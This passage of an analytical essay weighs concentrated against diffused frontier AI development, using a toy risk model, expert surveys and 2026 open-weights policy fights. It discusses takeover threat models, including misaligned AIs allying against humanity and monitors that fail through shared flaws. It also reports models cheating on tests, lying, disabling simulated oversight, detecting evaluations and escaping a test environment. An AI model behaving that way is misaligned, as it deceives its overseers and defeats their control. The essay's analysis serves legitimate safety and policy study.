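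None of these studies measured misaligned goals. Two models could give the same wrong answer about Colombian law and still have different aims. But Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. AI developers also have to specify how a system should behave, often with similar data and methods, and they could easily get the same parts wrong. The researcher Abram Demski similarly wrote in reply to Buterin that even hundreds of leading AI companies might not create real diversity if they all trained their systems in similar ways on similar data.

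A shared flaw could also disable monitoring. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software projects in which AI writes, defends and tests the code, and cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company using one developer's AI to monitor another's would want to know how closely the two models were related.

### Could misaligned systems cooperate?

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils, rather than obstruct one another. Their goals could be completely different, as long as each expected to get more from the alliance than from the existing order.

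The commenter GideonF replied that one of the misaligned AIs might prefer a deal with humans to an alliance with the other AIs. If three misaligned AIs split the future's resources evenly, each would get a third, whereas humanity could offer one of them 80 per cent for help against the others. Even if the AIs' alliance were certain to succeed, that AI would do better with humanity's deal as long as the deal had more than a 42 per cent chance of working. Finnveden doubted that humanity could credibly offer so much. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't enforce such a deal anyway, since the AI could betray them once it no longer needed them, and any tool it gave them for checking its promises might contain a trick.

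An alliance of AIs would face problems of trust too, but Bostrom noted that AI systems might be able to coordinate more effectively than people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment with coordination games in which language models made much more similar choices than people did when players had no incentive either to agree or to disagree. Systems that already tend to choose alike may need less communication to settle on a joint plan. This evidence is only suggestive, because picking an option in a game is very different from planning a takeover.

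Cooperation among misaligned AIs is much less of a threat when aligned systems hold most of the resources, because a misaligned AI then has few potential allies. It is most dangerous when alignment usually fails, and adding developers then also adds potential allies.

### How far ahead can the misaligned system be?

Containment could also fail because the aligned systems are too weak. Buterin said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that if every AI improves exponentially, their relative power stays the same. If improvement is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. In the worst case, whoever first makes a sudden leap could find all the later improvements before anyone else.

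Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, perhaps because it would think of an attack they hadn't prepared for. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, so a company that did the work would probably fall too far behind to help.

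A six-month delay seems fine to Davidson because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. His argument is strong if the misaligned AI needs its own factories and robots, since defenders would have time to notice the construction and catch up, but it is weaker if the AI can hack existing machines. Davidson also thinks Buterin's view should make people much happier about only one lab solving alignment, and he counts this as a reason against merging all the projects into one.

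In the August 2026 essay, Alexander argued that the danger of an open-weight model taking over would be limited, partly because open models lag behind closed ones, by his estimate by about six months. If closed models are aligned and an open one is dangerous, he reasoned, the closed models will have those six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. Even after that, he expected the offence–defence balance to favour the defenders.

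This argument depends on the leading systems being aligned. They are the first to reach each dangerous capability, so if they are misaligned, nothing stronger will exist during those six months to restrain them. They might also give false reassurance about the models that follow. Alexander says in the same passage that the leading systems aren't aligned yet. His immediate point was that open-weight developers can't ruin a situation that the big companies don't have under control either.

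Alexander expects a small disaster to alert people to criminal use of AI before a much larger one happens. He argues that AI should make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly, and that governments tend to overreact once something has gone wrong. He admits that this warning might never come, because attacks are so rare and AI progress is so fast. He doesn't expect any such warning from a misaligned superintelligence, because it would try to avoid alarming anyone until it was ready to win.

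Alexander's argument also conflicts with Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo wants rivals within three months of a misaligned leader so that they can resist it, while Alexander relies on a six-month gap between an aligned leader and a dangerous follower. Diffusion that closes the gap helps if the leader is misaligned but removes the warning time if the leader is aligned, and nobody can be sure in advance which it will be.

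Warning time is also useful only if the right people can act on it, which is why Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders need ten weeks to repair the flaws a new model can find, and attackers need two weeks to start exploiting them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the software is exposed for eight weeks. Giving defenders the model eight weeks earlier removes that exposure, at least for those the company has chosen. A small hospital outside the programme would still depend on its suppliers being in it, and defenders would lose much of their head start if outsiders already had a model nearly as good.

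Giving defenders early access works against criminals because the model does what defenders ask. If the model were misaligned, the programme would put it inside the banks and software companies that most need protection, before anyone else had a system good enough to check its repairs. Releasing it to everyone at once would put it in even more places, though more outsiders could examine it. Defenders would be safer if another developer's model reviewed every repair, even a somewhat weaker model, provided its developer hadn't distilled it from the one it was checking.

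## At what level of alignment difficulty does the answer change?

Each extra developer makes it harder for one group to take power, but might also deploy a misaligned system that the others can't contain. A small mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate this trade-off, but it can't predict outcomes.

Suppose the chance of a power grab is 10 per cent with one developer, and each added developer halves it. With *n* developers, the chance is *g*(*n*) = 10% ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 5 per cent for two and 2.5 per cent for three. Each developer also has an independent chance *h* of deploying a misaligned system that nobody contains. As in the urn argument, all of them avoid this with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The total risk, meaning the chance of at least one of the two disasters, is

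1 − (1 − *g*(*n*))(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Misalignment risk per developer (*h*) | 1 developer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% | Seven |
| 2% | 11.8% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | Three |
| 10% | 19.0% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 41.3% | 52.2% | One |

Going from one developer to seven cuts the total risk from about 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent if alignment is easy, but raises it from 19 to 52 per cent if alignment is hard. In the middle case, adding a second and third developer lowers the risk, but adding a fourth raises it, and the risk is higher with seven developers than with one.

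### When does one more developer help?

Adding a developer lowers the total risk if it raises the chance of avoiding both disasters:

(1 − *g*(*n* + 1))(1 − *h*)ⁿ⁺¹ > (1 − *g*(*n*))(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *h*)ⁿ and rearranging gives

*h* < (*g*(*n*) − *g*(*n* + 1)) ÷ (1 − *g*(*n* + 1)).

The numerator is the fall in the risk of a power grab, and the denominator is close to 1 with these numbers. So another developer helps only while it lowers the risk of a power grab by more than it raises the risk from misalignment.

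| Change in the number of developers | Fall in power-grab risk | Lowers total risk if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|
| One to two | 5 points | 5.3% |
| Two to three | 2.5 points | 2.6% |
| Three to four | 1.25 points | 1.3% |
| Four to five | 0.63 points | 0.63% |
| Six to seven | 0.16 points | 0.16% |
| Seven to eight | 0.08 points | 0.08% |

The level of difficulty at which adding another developer stops being a good idea therefore depends on how many there already are. The first few rivals provide most of the protection against a power grab, so each later one is justified only if alignment is about twice as easy as it had to be for the one before. Someone can consistently want a second developer and oppose a fifth. Above 5.3 per cent, one developer is better than any larger number.

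The same test applies in reverse to mergers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that might eventually carry out all the largest training runs. It concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but adds that rising costs are already concentrating frontier training among very few developers. In the model, merging four developers into one lowers the total risk only if *h* is above about 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, the merger raises the risk from 8.9 to 11.8 per cent, and at 10 per cent it lowers the risk from 35 to 19 per cent.

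The test also applies to open weights, although downloading a model doesn't make someone a new developer. Suppose two developers exist and publishing a model would reduce the chance of a power grab from 5 to 4 per cent. Publishing is then worthwhile if it adds less than about one percentage point of other risks, including accidents with retrained copies. Most downloads add almost no misalignment risk, but people who are months behind the leading developers and short of hardware may not reduce the chance of a power grab by much either.

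These thresholds all assume that each additional developer halves the risk of a power grab. If each one cut it by a tenth, a second developer would be worth adding only if *h* were below 1.1 per cent, instead of 5.3. Some of the risk may not depend on the number of developers, since a president with emergency powers could commandeer every company in the country. If that accounted for half of the original 10 per cent, the threshold for a second developer would be 2.7 per cent. Research on divided armies doesn't give a rate to use here, and in Böhmelt and Pilster's data the risk of a coup attempt rose again once there were more than about two equally strong forces.

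### Racing, shared flaws and containment

The model gives each developer a fixed misalignment risk, *h*. If competition makes every developer less careful, that risk rises with the number of developers. For example, if each developer's risk is *h* multiplied by the number of developers, a lone developer with a risk of 2 per cent would have a risk of 4 per cent once it had a rival. The best number of developers would then fall from three to one when *h* is 2 per cent, and from seven to four when *h* is 0.1 per cent.

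Shared flaws have the opposite effect. Suppose a lone developer has a 10 per cent risk from misalignment, made up mostly of a 9.1 per cent chance of a flaw in methods that every developer uses, with its own mistakes adding only 1 per cent. The best number of developers is then four, with a total risk of 13.8 per cent, while the total for a lone developer is still 19 per cent. The shared flaw would cause a disaster whether there were one developer or ten, so only the independent part of the risk counts against adding a developer.

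So the answer doesn't depend on how hard alignment is in general. Adding developers could be sensible even if alignment is extremely hard, provided they would all fail together anyway. But those developers might be poor at detecting one another's secret loyalties, in which case the power-grab risk would fall more slowly than the model assumes.

Containment also makes larger numbers of developers safer. Suppose *h* would be 10 per cent for a lone developer, but having at least one rival halves the chance that a misaligned system goes uncontained. Total risk then falls from 19 per cent with one developer to 14.3 per cent with two, and rises to 16.4 per cent with three.

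Scher doubts that aligned systems could provide this much protection. He expects superhuman AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years and produce many lethal technologies. Defenders would have to stop every one. If they had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten, their chance of stopping them all would be only about 60 per cent.

The model also treats power grabs and misalignment as unrelated, which probably understates the benefits of diffusion. Someone preparing a coup might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits, then rush it into military use without proper testing. Both steps make it more likely that a misaligned system ends up controlling weapons. If having more developers discourages such attempts, it removes some misalignment risk as well as adding some.

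### Misuse when alignment is easy

If *h* were zero, the best number of developers in the model would be unlimited, because adding more would make nothing worse. But an AI system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a user who wants to start an epidemic.

Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent, but each developer also adds a 1 per cent chance that someone uses its models for a catastrophic attack. The best number of developers then falls from seven to four. With four developers, the total risk is 5.5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent without misuse. Easy alignment removes one objection to spreading AI widely, but the risk of misuse still limits how far to spread it.

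Misuse depends more on how people get access to a model than on how many developers there are. Five companies that monitor their customers might enable fewer attacks than one that publishes its model's weights. Publication also creates much of the danger all at once. After a million people have a model, giving it to another million adds less danger, and so does publishing a second model with the same abilities. The assumption that each developer adds the same amount of risk is therefore more accurate for new laboratories than for open-weight releases.

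Experts seem to regard misuse as more than a minor remaining risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030. They answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons.

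| Risk | No further AI-specific precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The definition of power centralisation also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so 18 per cent isn't an estimate of the chance of a coup. The study did not specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined different ones. Still, the three risks are close enough that none looks negligible compared with the others.

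### Monopoly or delay?

In the hard case, a monopoly is the safest option in the model, but going from three developers to one lowers the risk of disaster only from 28.9 to 19 per cent. Waiting until research brings *h* down from 10 to 2 per cent would lower it much more, to 8.2 per cent with three developers or 11.8 per cent with one.

The model makes monopoly look better than it is because it leaves out the case of no developers, where both risks are zero and so are the benefits. If alignment is hard, that is at least as strong a reason for nobody to deploy such systems yet as for letting one organisation do it. Waiting also has downsides, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and it makes later deployment safer only if people use the time to make alignment easier.

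A monopoly might make delay easier. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Rose Hadshar agreed that stopping one project could be much easier than stopping many at once, because fewer people would need persuading. Another commenter thought a merger would slow AI progress massively, and considered this the most important point in the discussion. But Hadshar and Tom Davidson also suggest that a government that merged its projects to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead, which is one of their reasons to doubt that a merger would reduce the danger of a race.

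Timing could also make the number of developers almost irrelevant. The model's formula works best when several developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. If the leader's system is powerful enough to take over at once, the developers behind it arrive too late to stop either a misaligned system or the owner of an aligned one from taking power. The risk of a power grab then stays at 10 per cent and only the leader's misalignment risk counts, so with *h* at 10 per cent the total is 19 per cent however many followers there are. The total depends on who leads and how careful they are, although more followers could still raise it by making the leader hurry.

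### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson weighed these considerations in late 2024 without putting them into a model. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* examines how merging American efforts would affect racing, concentration of power and the theft of AI models.

They expected a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also reduce it and companies sometimes compete to look safer. China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up, or trying harder to steal the Western model. They therefore doubted that a merger would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over. Their doubt also fits the model. Merging four Western projects into one removes three chances of a misaligned system, or a net two if China responds by adding a project. In that case, the merger lowers total risk only if *h* is above 4.5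 per cent, instead of 3 per cent.

The effect on power seemed clearer to them. A single project would have more resources and no Western competitor able to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. And it would probably work more closely with the government, since there is only one president and a limited number of senior officials to oversee AI. Checks and balances could reduce these dangers, but they would be policies that a very powerful project might later ignore, and competition is harder to remove.

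They thought one project would be easier to defend against theft but a more tempting target. A large merged project could also employ more people than the separate ones had, which would give spies more ways in.

They leaned against a merger but listed several ways they might be wrong. One, which is essentially the subject of the model, was that the dangers of AI takeover or of spreading extremely destructive technology might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They doubted it, but said they hadn't modelled the comparison and that they put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do.

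A commenter objected that the whole argument seemed to depend on that low estimate. The commenter argued that concentrated power is a danger only if humans still hold it, and would prefer almost any human group in charge to an accidental and permanent loss of control. Hadshar replied that the case for merging would be unclear even with a much higher estimate, because the race with China might get worse and governments could regulate the race among Western companies.

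Under the model, some of this disagreement appears smaller than it sounds. If five independent developers pose a total risk below 10 per cent, each poses a risk of at most about 2 per cent, and the best number of developers is at least three. Scher, who wanted as few projects as possible, used 5 per cent per project as an example. At that level, the total risk is nearly the same with one developer (14.5 per cent) as with two (14.3), but much higher with six (26.7). This is close to Davidson's view in 2025 that two projects were probably better than either one or six. None of them used this model, and their views would diverge again if the risk per project were higher than 5 per cent.

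Hadshar and Davidson also thought that whether either arrangement was done well or badly mattered more than the number of projects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. In the model, suppose good oversight cut a single project's chance of a power grab from 10 to 4 per cent, and a second developer would still halve the remaining risk. Adding the second developer would then be worthwhile only if *h* were below 2 per cent. If someone who ignored safety controlled the single project, both *g* and *h* would be higher than the model assumes.

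Several organisations could use frontier AI independently even if only one developed it. In one design in the essay, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. Davidson suggested more than five companies. Only one project would then train new frontier models, but much of the power that comes from selling and using AI would be divided. However, fine-tuning can introduce misalignment, and the people running the central project would still have the newest system first. A secret loyalty built into the shared models would also reach every company.

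### Is a dictatorship as bad as losing control?

Adding the two risks together treats a power grab and an uncontained misaligned system as equally bad. Few people would choose exactly that exchange rate. If losing control counts as a loss of 1 and a dictatorship as a loss of *w*, and only the loss of control counts when both happen, the expected loss is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ(1 − *wg*(*n*)).

The rule for adding a developer stays the same, with *wg* in place of *g*.

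| How bad a dictatorship is, compared with losing control | A second developer helps if *h* is below |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 0.5% |
| Half as bad | 2.6% |
| Equally bad | 5.3% |
| Twice as bad | 11.1% |

People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about how widely to spread frontier AI. If *h* is 2 per cent, someone who thinks dictatorship is a tenth as bad as losing control should want one developer, and someone who thinks the two are equally bad should want three.

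Many writers on AI risk assume that losing control of AI would be far worse than a human takeover, because it could mean extinction. Davidson leans the other way in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thinks today's AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, partly because developers reward them for good behaviour, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness. A person who takes over the world is also unlikely to be average, and may be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. Such a ruler might also make disastrous mistakes that a much more intelligent AI would avoid.

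Present AIs are a poor guide to how an AI that takes over would behave, because its training must have failed at least in part. Davidson accepts this but argues that developers might fail to make an AI accept human control and still give it mostly decent values. He also worries that future systems will learn mainly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity instead of kindness. A system trained this way might use the world's resources for something people consider almost worthless.

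In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a researcher posting as evhub replied that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. When alignment is hard, AI systems are more likely to take over, and the ones that do are likely to have worse values. If this is correct, *w* falls as *h* rises, rather than being a fixed matter of taste. Difficult alignment then weakens the case for extra developers in two ways, by making each one more dangerous and by making the disaster they help to prevent relatively less important.

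Another commenter stressed that a dictatorship, unlike extinction, leaves some chance of a better government later. The reply was that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler with advanced AI might replace almost everyone with machines he preferred. Hadshar thought some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. A dictatorship that collapses after five years is a smaller loss than one that AI police make permanent, so *w* also depends on how long the new ruler could last. The case for diffusion is strongest for people who expect a seizure of power to be permanent.

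### How hard does alignment look?

Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed a scale of five levels of alignment difficulty: trivial, as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as the mathematical problem P versus NP, and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats disagreement about where alignment falls on this scale as a major reason experts' views of AI risk vary so much. It guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 per cent of the necessary work, and recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying time.

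*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it argues that alignment hasn't improved enough to keep up with the rising stakes, and that models aren't yet robust when people deliberately try to make them misbehave.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike had wondered whether models would stay aligned after a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Some theories predicted that such training would produce agents that deceive people to pursue their own aims. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that early models trained heavily this way were concerning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Even so, he thinks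 the problem increasingly looks solvable.

Companies have also corrected some faults after users noticed them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much. Scher thought this might make firms seem responsive to customers, but on balance the events of 2025 made him somewhat more doubtful that customer pressure would keep misaligned models off the market.

Other findings are more worrying and make a very low value of *h* harder to assume. In his exchange with Scher, Davidson wrote that there was basically no empirical evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. Since then, models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, training on insecure code has made models misbehave on unrelated tasks, and experimental OpenAI models have escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. None of this proves that ordinary training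 gives a model a lasting aim of gaining power.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why good behaviour in current models doesn't settle how hard alignment is. According to the essay, developers will probably succeed if they can detect and evaluate every problem, but there is little evidence against Apollo-level difficulty. People can still check much of what today's models do, and the harder test will come when they can't. Developers also train against the misbehaviour they find, so a model may look better either because its aims have improved or because its remaining faults are harder to see.

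Most of this evidence comes from a few leading companies. When a government funds another developer, the relevant *h* is that of the new developer, which may have less experience, less money for testing and a different attitude to risk. The value of *h* also depends on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent with political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". In the model, more effort would change both the total risk and the best number of developers.

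Expert surveys can't supply the missing number either. Suppose the 17 per cent for misalignment that Saeri and colleagues found came from five equally risky, independent developers, each with a risk of about 3.7 per cent. A sixth developer with the same risk would be worth adding if it halved the survey's 18 per cent for power centralisation, because the threshold would then be 9.9 per cent. If it reduced that figure by only a tenth, the threshold would be 2.1 per cent and adding it would do more harm than good. Even if experts agreed on the size of both dangers, the decision would still depend on how much protection the sixth developer provides.

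People will learn only slowly from experience how large *h* is. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 5 per cent, they would need to see about 60 independent deployments of dangerously capable systems without a catastrophe. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent, the value at which seven developers are best, they would need to see about 3,000. Deployments of systems too weak to take over don't count towards either total, because they would end without a catastrophe whether or not the systems were aligned.

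## What can be decided while the difficulty is unknown?

Developers and governments have to decide how widely to spread frontier AI long before anyone has seen thousands of safe deployments. Withholding a model's weights is easier to undo than publishing them, because a company can publish them later but can't get them back once they're out. Licences don't restore control either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

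### When is it worth waiting?

As an invented example, suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model that has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned. Publishing is worth 10 if the model is aligned and −20 if it isn't, and keeping it closed is worth 0. Publishing today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than never publishing.

Now suppose the developer could wait a year and find out whether the model is misaligned. The delay lowers the value of publishing an aligned model from 10 to 8, but the developer never publishes a misaligned one. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

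More generally, let *q* be the chance that the model is misaligned, *L* the loss from publishing a misaligned model, and *c* the benefit that delay costs if the model is aligned. Waiting for a definite answer beats publishing at once if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

In the example, the left side is 6, so publishing immediately would be better only if the delay destroyed more than 8.6 of the 10.

Real evidence would be less reliable. If tests caught 80 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of aligned ones, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 8 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20, or about 3.8. If the developer learned nothing, publishing after a year would be worth −0.4, less than publishing at the start.

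The value of a delay therefore depends partly on what people can learn during it. Testers can find out within weeks how well a model hacks, because they can ask it to try. Misalignment is harder to test for, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The risk of misuse is therefore a better reason for a short delay than the risk of misalignment. A short delay also gives defenders time to repair software, which is useful even if nobody learns anything about the model's aims.

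The unilateralist's curse limits what one cautious developer can achieve by withholding a model. If a rival publishes an equally risky model a month later, the cautious developer has delayed the danger by only a month.

### What could become permanent during the wait?

Keeping weights closed can also have irreversible consequences. Withheld weights can be released later only if someone is still willing and free to release them. If a few people use their exclusive access to take power, they may never allow anyone else to have the technology.

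Suppose that, with probability *k*, someone permanently seizes power during the year of waiting and publication would have prevented it. If such a seizure is as bad as publishing a misaligned model, waiting with the imperfect tests is worth about 3.8(1 − *k*) − 20*k*. Publishing at once is better if *k* is above 12 per cent.

Only the part of the danger that publication would prevent counts towards *k*. If the chance of a seizure of power that year were 5 per cent and open weights would reduce it by a fifth, *k* would be 1 per cent and waiting would still be much better. A large reduction is hard to assume, because open models lag behind closed ones and most people have little computing power. But a developer could keep postponing the decision, and without a date for review the delay could become a permanent monopoly that nobody chose. If *k* is 3 per cent a year, it comes to 14 per cent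 over five years, and the benefits of publication may keep shrinking during that time.

Controls introduced for safety can change who holds power. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the US government began deciding in July which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. If CNBC's sources are right, a government now has some of the power that advocates of diffusion feared a company would have.

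### How do the policies compare?

Policies can spread copies of a model, access to use it, the ability to train a new one, or only knowledge of what it can do, so publishing weights and keeping everything secret are not the only options.

| Policy | What it spreads | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Copies of the model | Nobody can cut users off, including criminals | Flawed copies stay in use | Misuse and accidents with retrained copies |
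| Delayed or staged release | The same copies, later | Defenders get a head start | Some faults come to light before publication | Insiders' temporary lead, and faults that testers miss |
| Broad access without weights | Use of the model | Many people benefit, but a few can exclude them | The owner can correct or withdraw the model | Abuse by whoever controls access |
| Several regulated developers | The ability to train frontier models | Rivals can check one another | Each developer adds risk, though rules may reduce it | Racing, or one government commanding them all |
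| Public oversight and audit | Knowledge of models and decisions | Plots are harder to hide | More people look for misalignment | Overseers who can't stop what they find |
| One project with internal checks | Access for selected people | Safety from a coup depends on the checks | Fewest separate systems, and one project to pause | A takeover by the project's leaders or its government |

Forethought's proposal to share dangerous capabilities among executives, employees, auditors and politicians of all parties would strengthen the checks on a single project. A plotter would have to deceive or recruit more people, and those people would have AI good enough to investigate him. The proposal also adds no new training runs, so it still makes some sense if alignment is hard. However, everyone would rely on the same model, so a hidden loyalty or flaw in it could mislead them all. The project's leaders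 could also try to cut off the others' access just before a coup, so someone else would need to be able to keep the service running.

Having several regulated developers would avoid dependence on one model. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Regulation could therefore protect the existing companies from competition and make them more dependent on the government that certifies them. Whether that is bad depends partly on how hard alignment is. A barrier that keeps out a careless new developer looks useful if alignment is hard and mostly anticompetitive if it is easy.

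Andy Konwinski objects to a few companies controlling access to frontier AI, even if they mean well. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that let it silently worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training competing AI, and reversed it after criticism. Konwinski was troubled less by the decision than by Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He argues that safety depends on many people being able to find and correct mistakes, as in aviation and medicine. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models.

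Konwinski's argument supports giving outside researchers much better access, but people in aviation can learn from accidents because those accidents leave the rest of the world intact. The research commons would help whether alignment was easy or hard if it mainly studied existing models, but if it also trained frontier models, it would be another developer that could make a fatal mistake. Konwinski says it wouldn't try to recreate the frontier laboratories or match their budgets, though he hopes it would find new architectures as well as new alignment methods. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, so he has a commercial interest in wider access to frontier AI.

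### Public knowledge with closed weights

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a combination of these policies in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to build something more powerful. A few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the systems were aligned, and company leaders and a few White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that this group believed was aligned. If the system really was aligned, the same people would have unprecedented power.

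Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. Secrecy might also fail against the rival it is meant to keep out. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He would keep weights away from terrorists but make much of the rest public. Once a company's systems reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish the results of its best internal models. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, so they could do alignment research and try to make the models misbehave. The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems aren't endangering people, and let employees criticise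 it in public without prior approval.

This would address a weakness of ordinary open-weight releases, which give outsiders older models and little information about what insiders have. Kokotajlo thinks it could lead to 10 to 1,000 times as much effort being spent on examining the safety case and studying the models. The additional researchers may still miss a fault that nobody knows how to detect, but they would add scrutiny without creating another frontier system.

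The same small group would still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo admits, though more people would know what it was doing. One commenter thought this was inadequate because whoever chose a superintelligence's goals would hold the power, and no existing process could faithfully combine everyone's preferences. That is a good reason to give courts, legislators or regulators the power to intervene, but it does little to justify secrecy, since they can't intervene in something they don't know about.

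Publicity could also make racing worse if it showed followers that they were nearly level with the leader. Theoretical models of AI races give different results on whether information helps, depending on whether developers can respond to one another. Kokotajlo's proposal therefore depends on his judgement that the race is already near full speed, which he says he isn't confident in.

### The dispute over Chinese open weights

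Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the argument about open weights politically urgent in July 2026, when American companies were already adopting cheap Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several restrictions the year before. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. Officials also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A public warning and supply-chain rules were discussed too, but colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these efforts.

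K3 revived the discussion. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Both were planning to go public and stood to gain if cheaper competitors disappeared.

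On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published a letter opposing restrictions on open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Microsoft's page with the letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories nevertheless argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature limits on open models.

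The letter warns that closed models may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, which is a reasonable argument for more scrutiny. It doesn't discuss what to do if an open model turns out to be misaligned after publication. Many of the signatories also profit when customers run open models. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out data centres, and Hugging Face hosts the weights. OpenAI's interests are more mixed, since it mainly sells closed models but has also published open ones.

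Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later Dario Amodei published a statement saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, and that an authoritarian government's most dangerous model might be one it never published. Anthropic supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years.

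This position suits uncertainty about alignment difficulty better than a ban or an unconditional right to publish, because it makes publication depend on tests of each model. But it would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and limits on distillation would slow competitors that undercut its prices, and developers of open models might find it harder to pass tests designed for developers who keep control of their systems. Kai-Fu Lee, who has a competing interest as founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, drew attention to Anthropic's absence from the letter, The Next Web reported.

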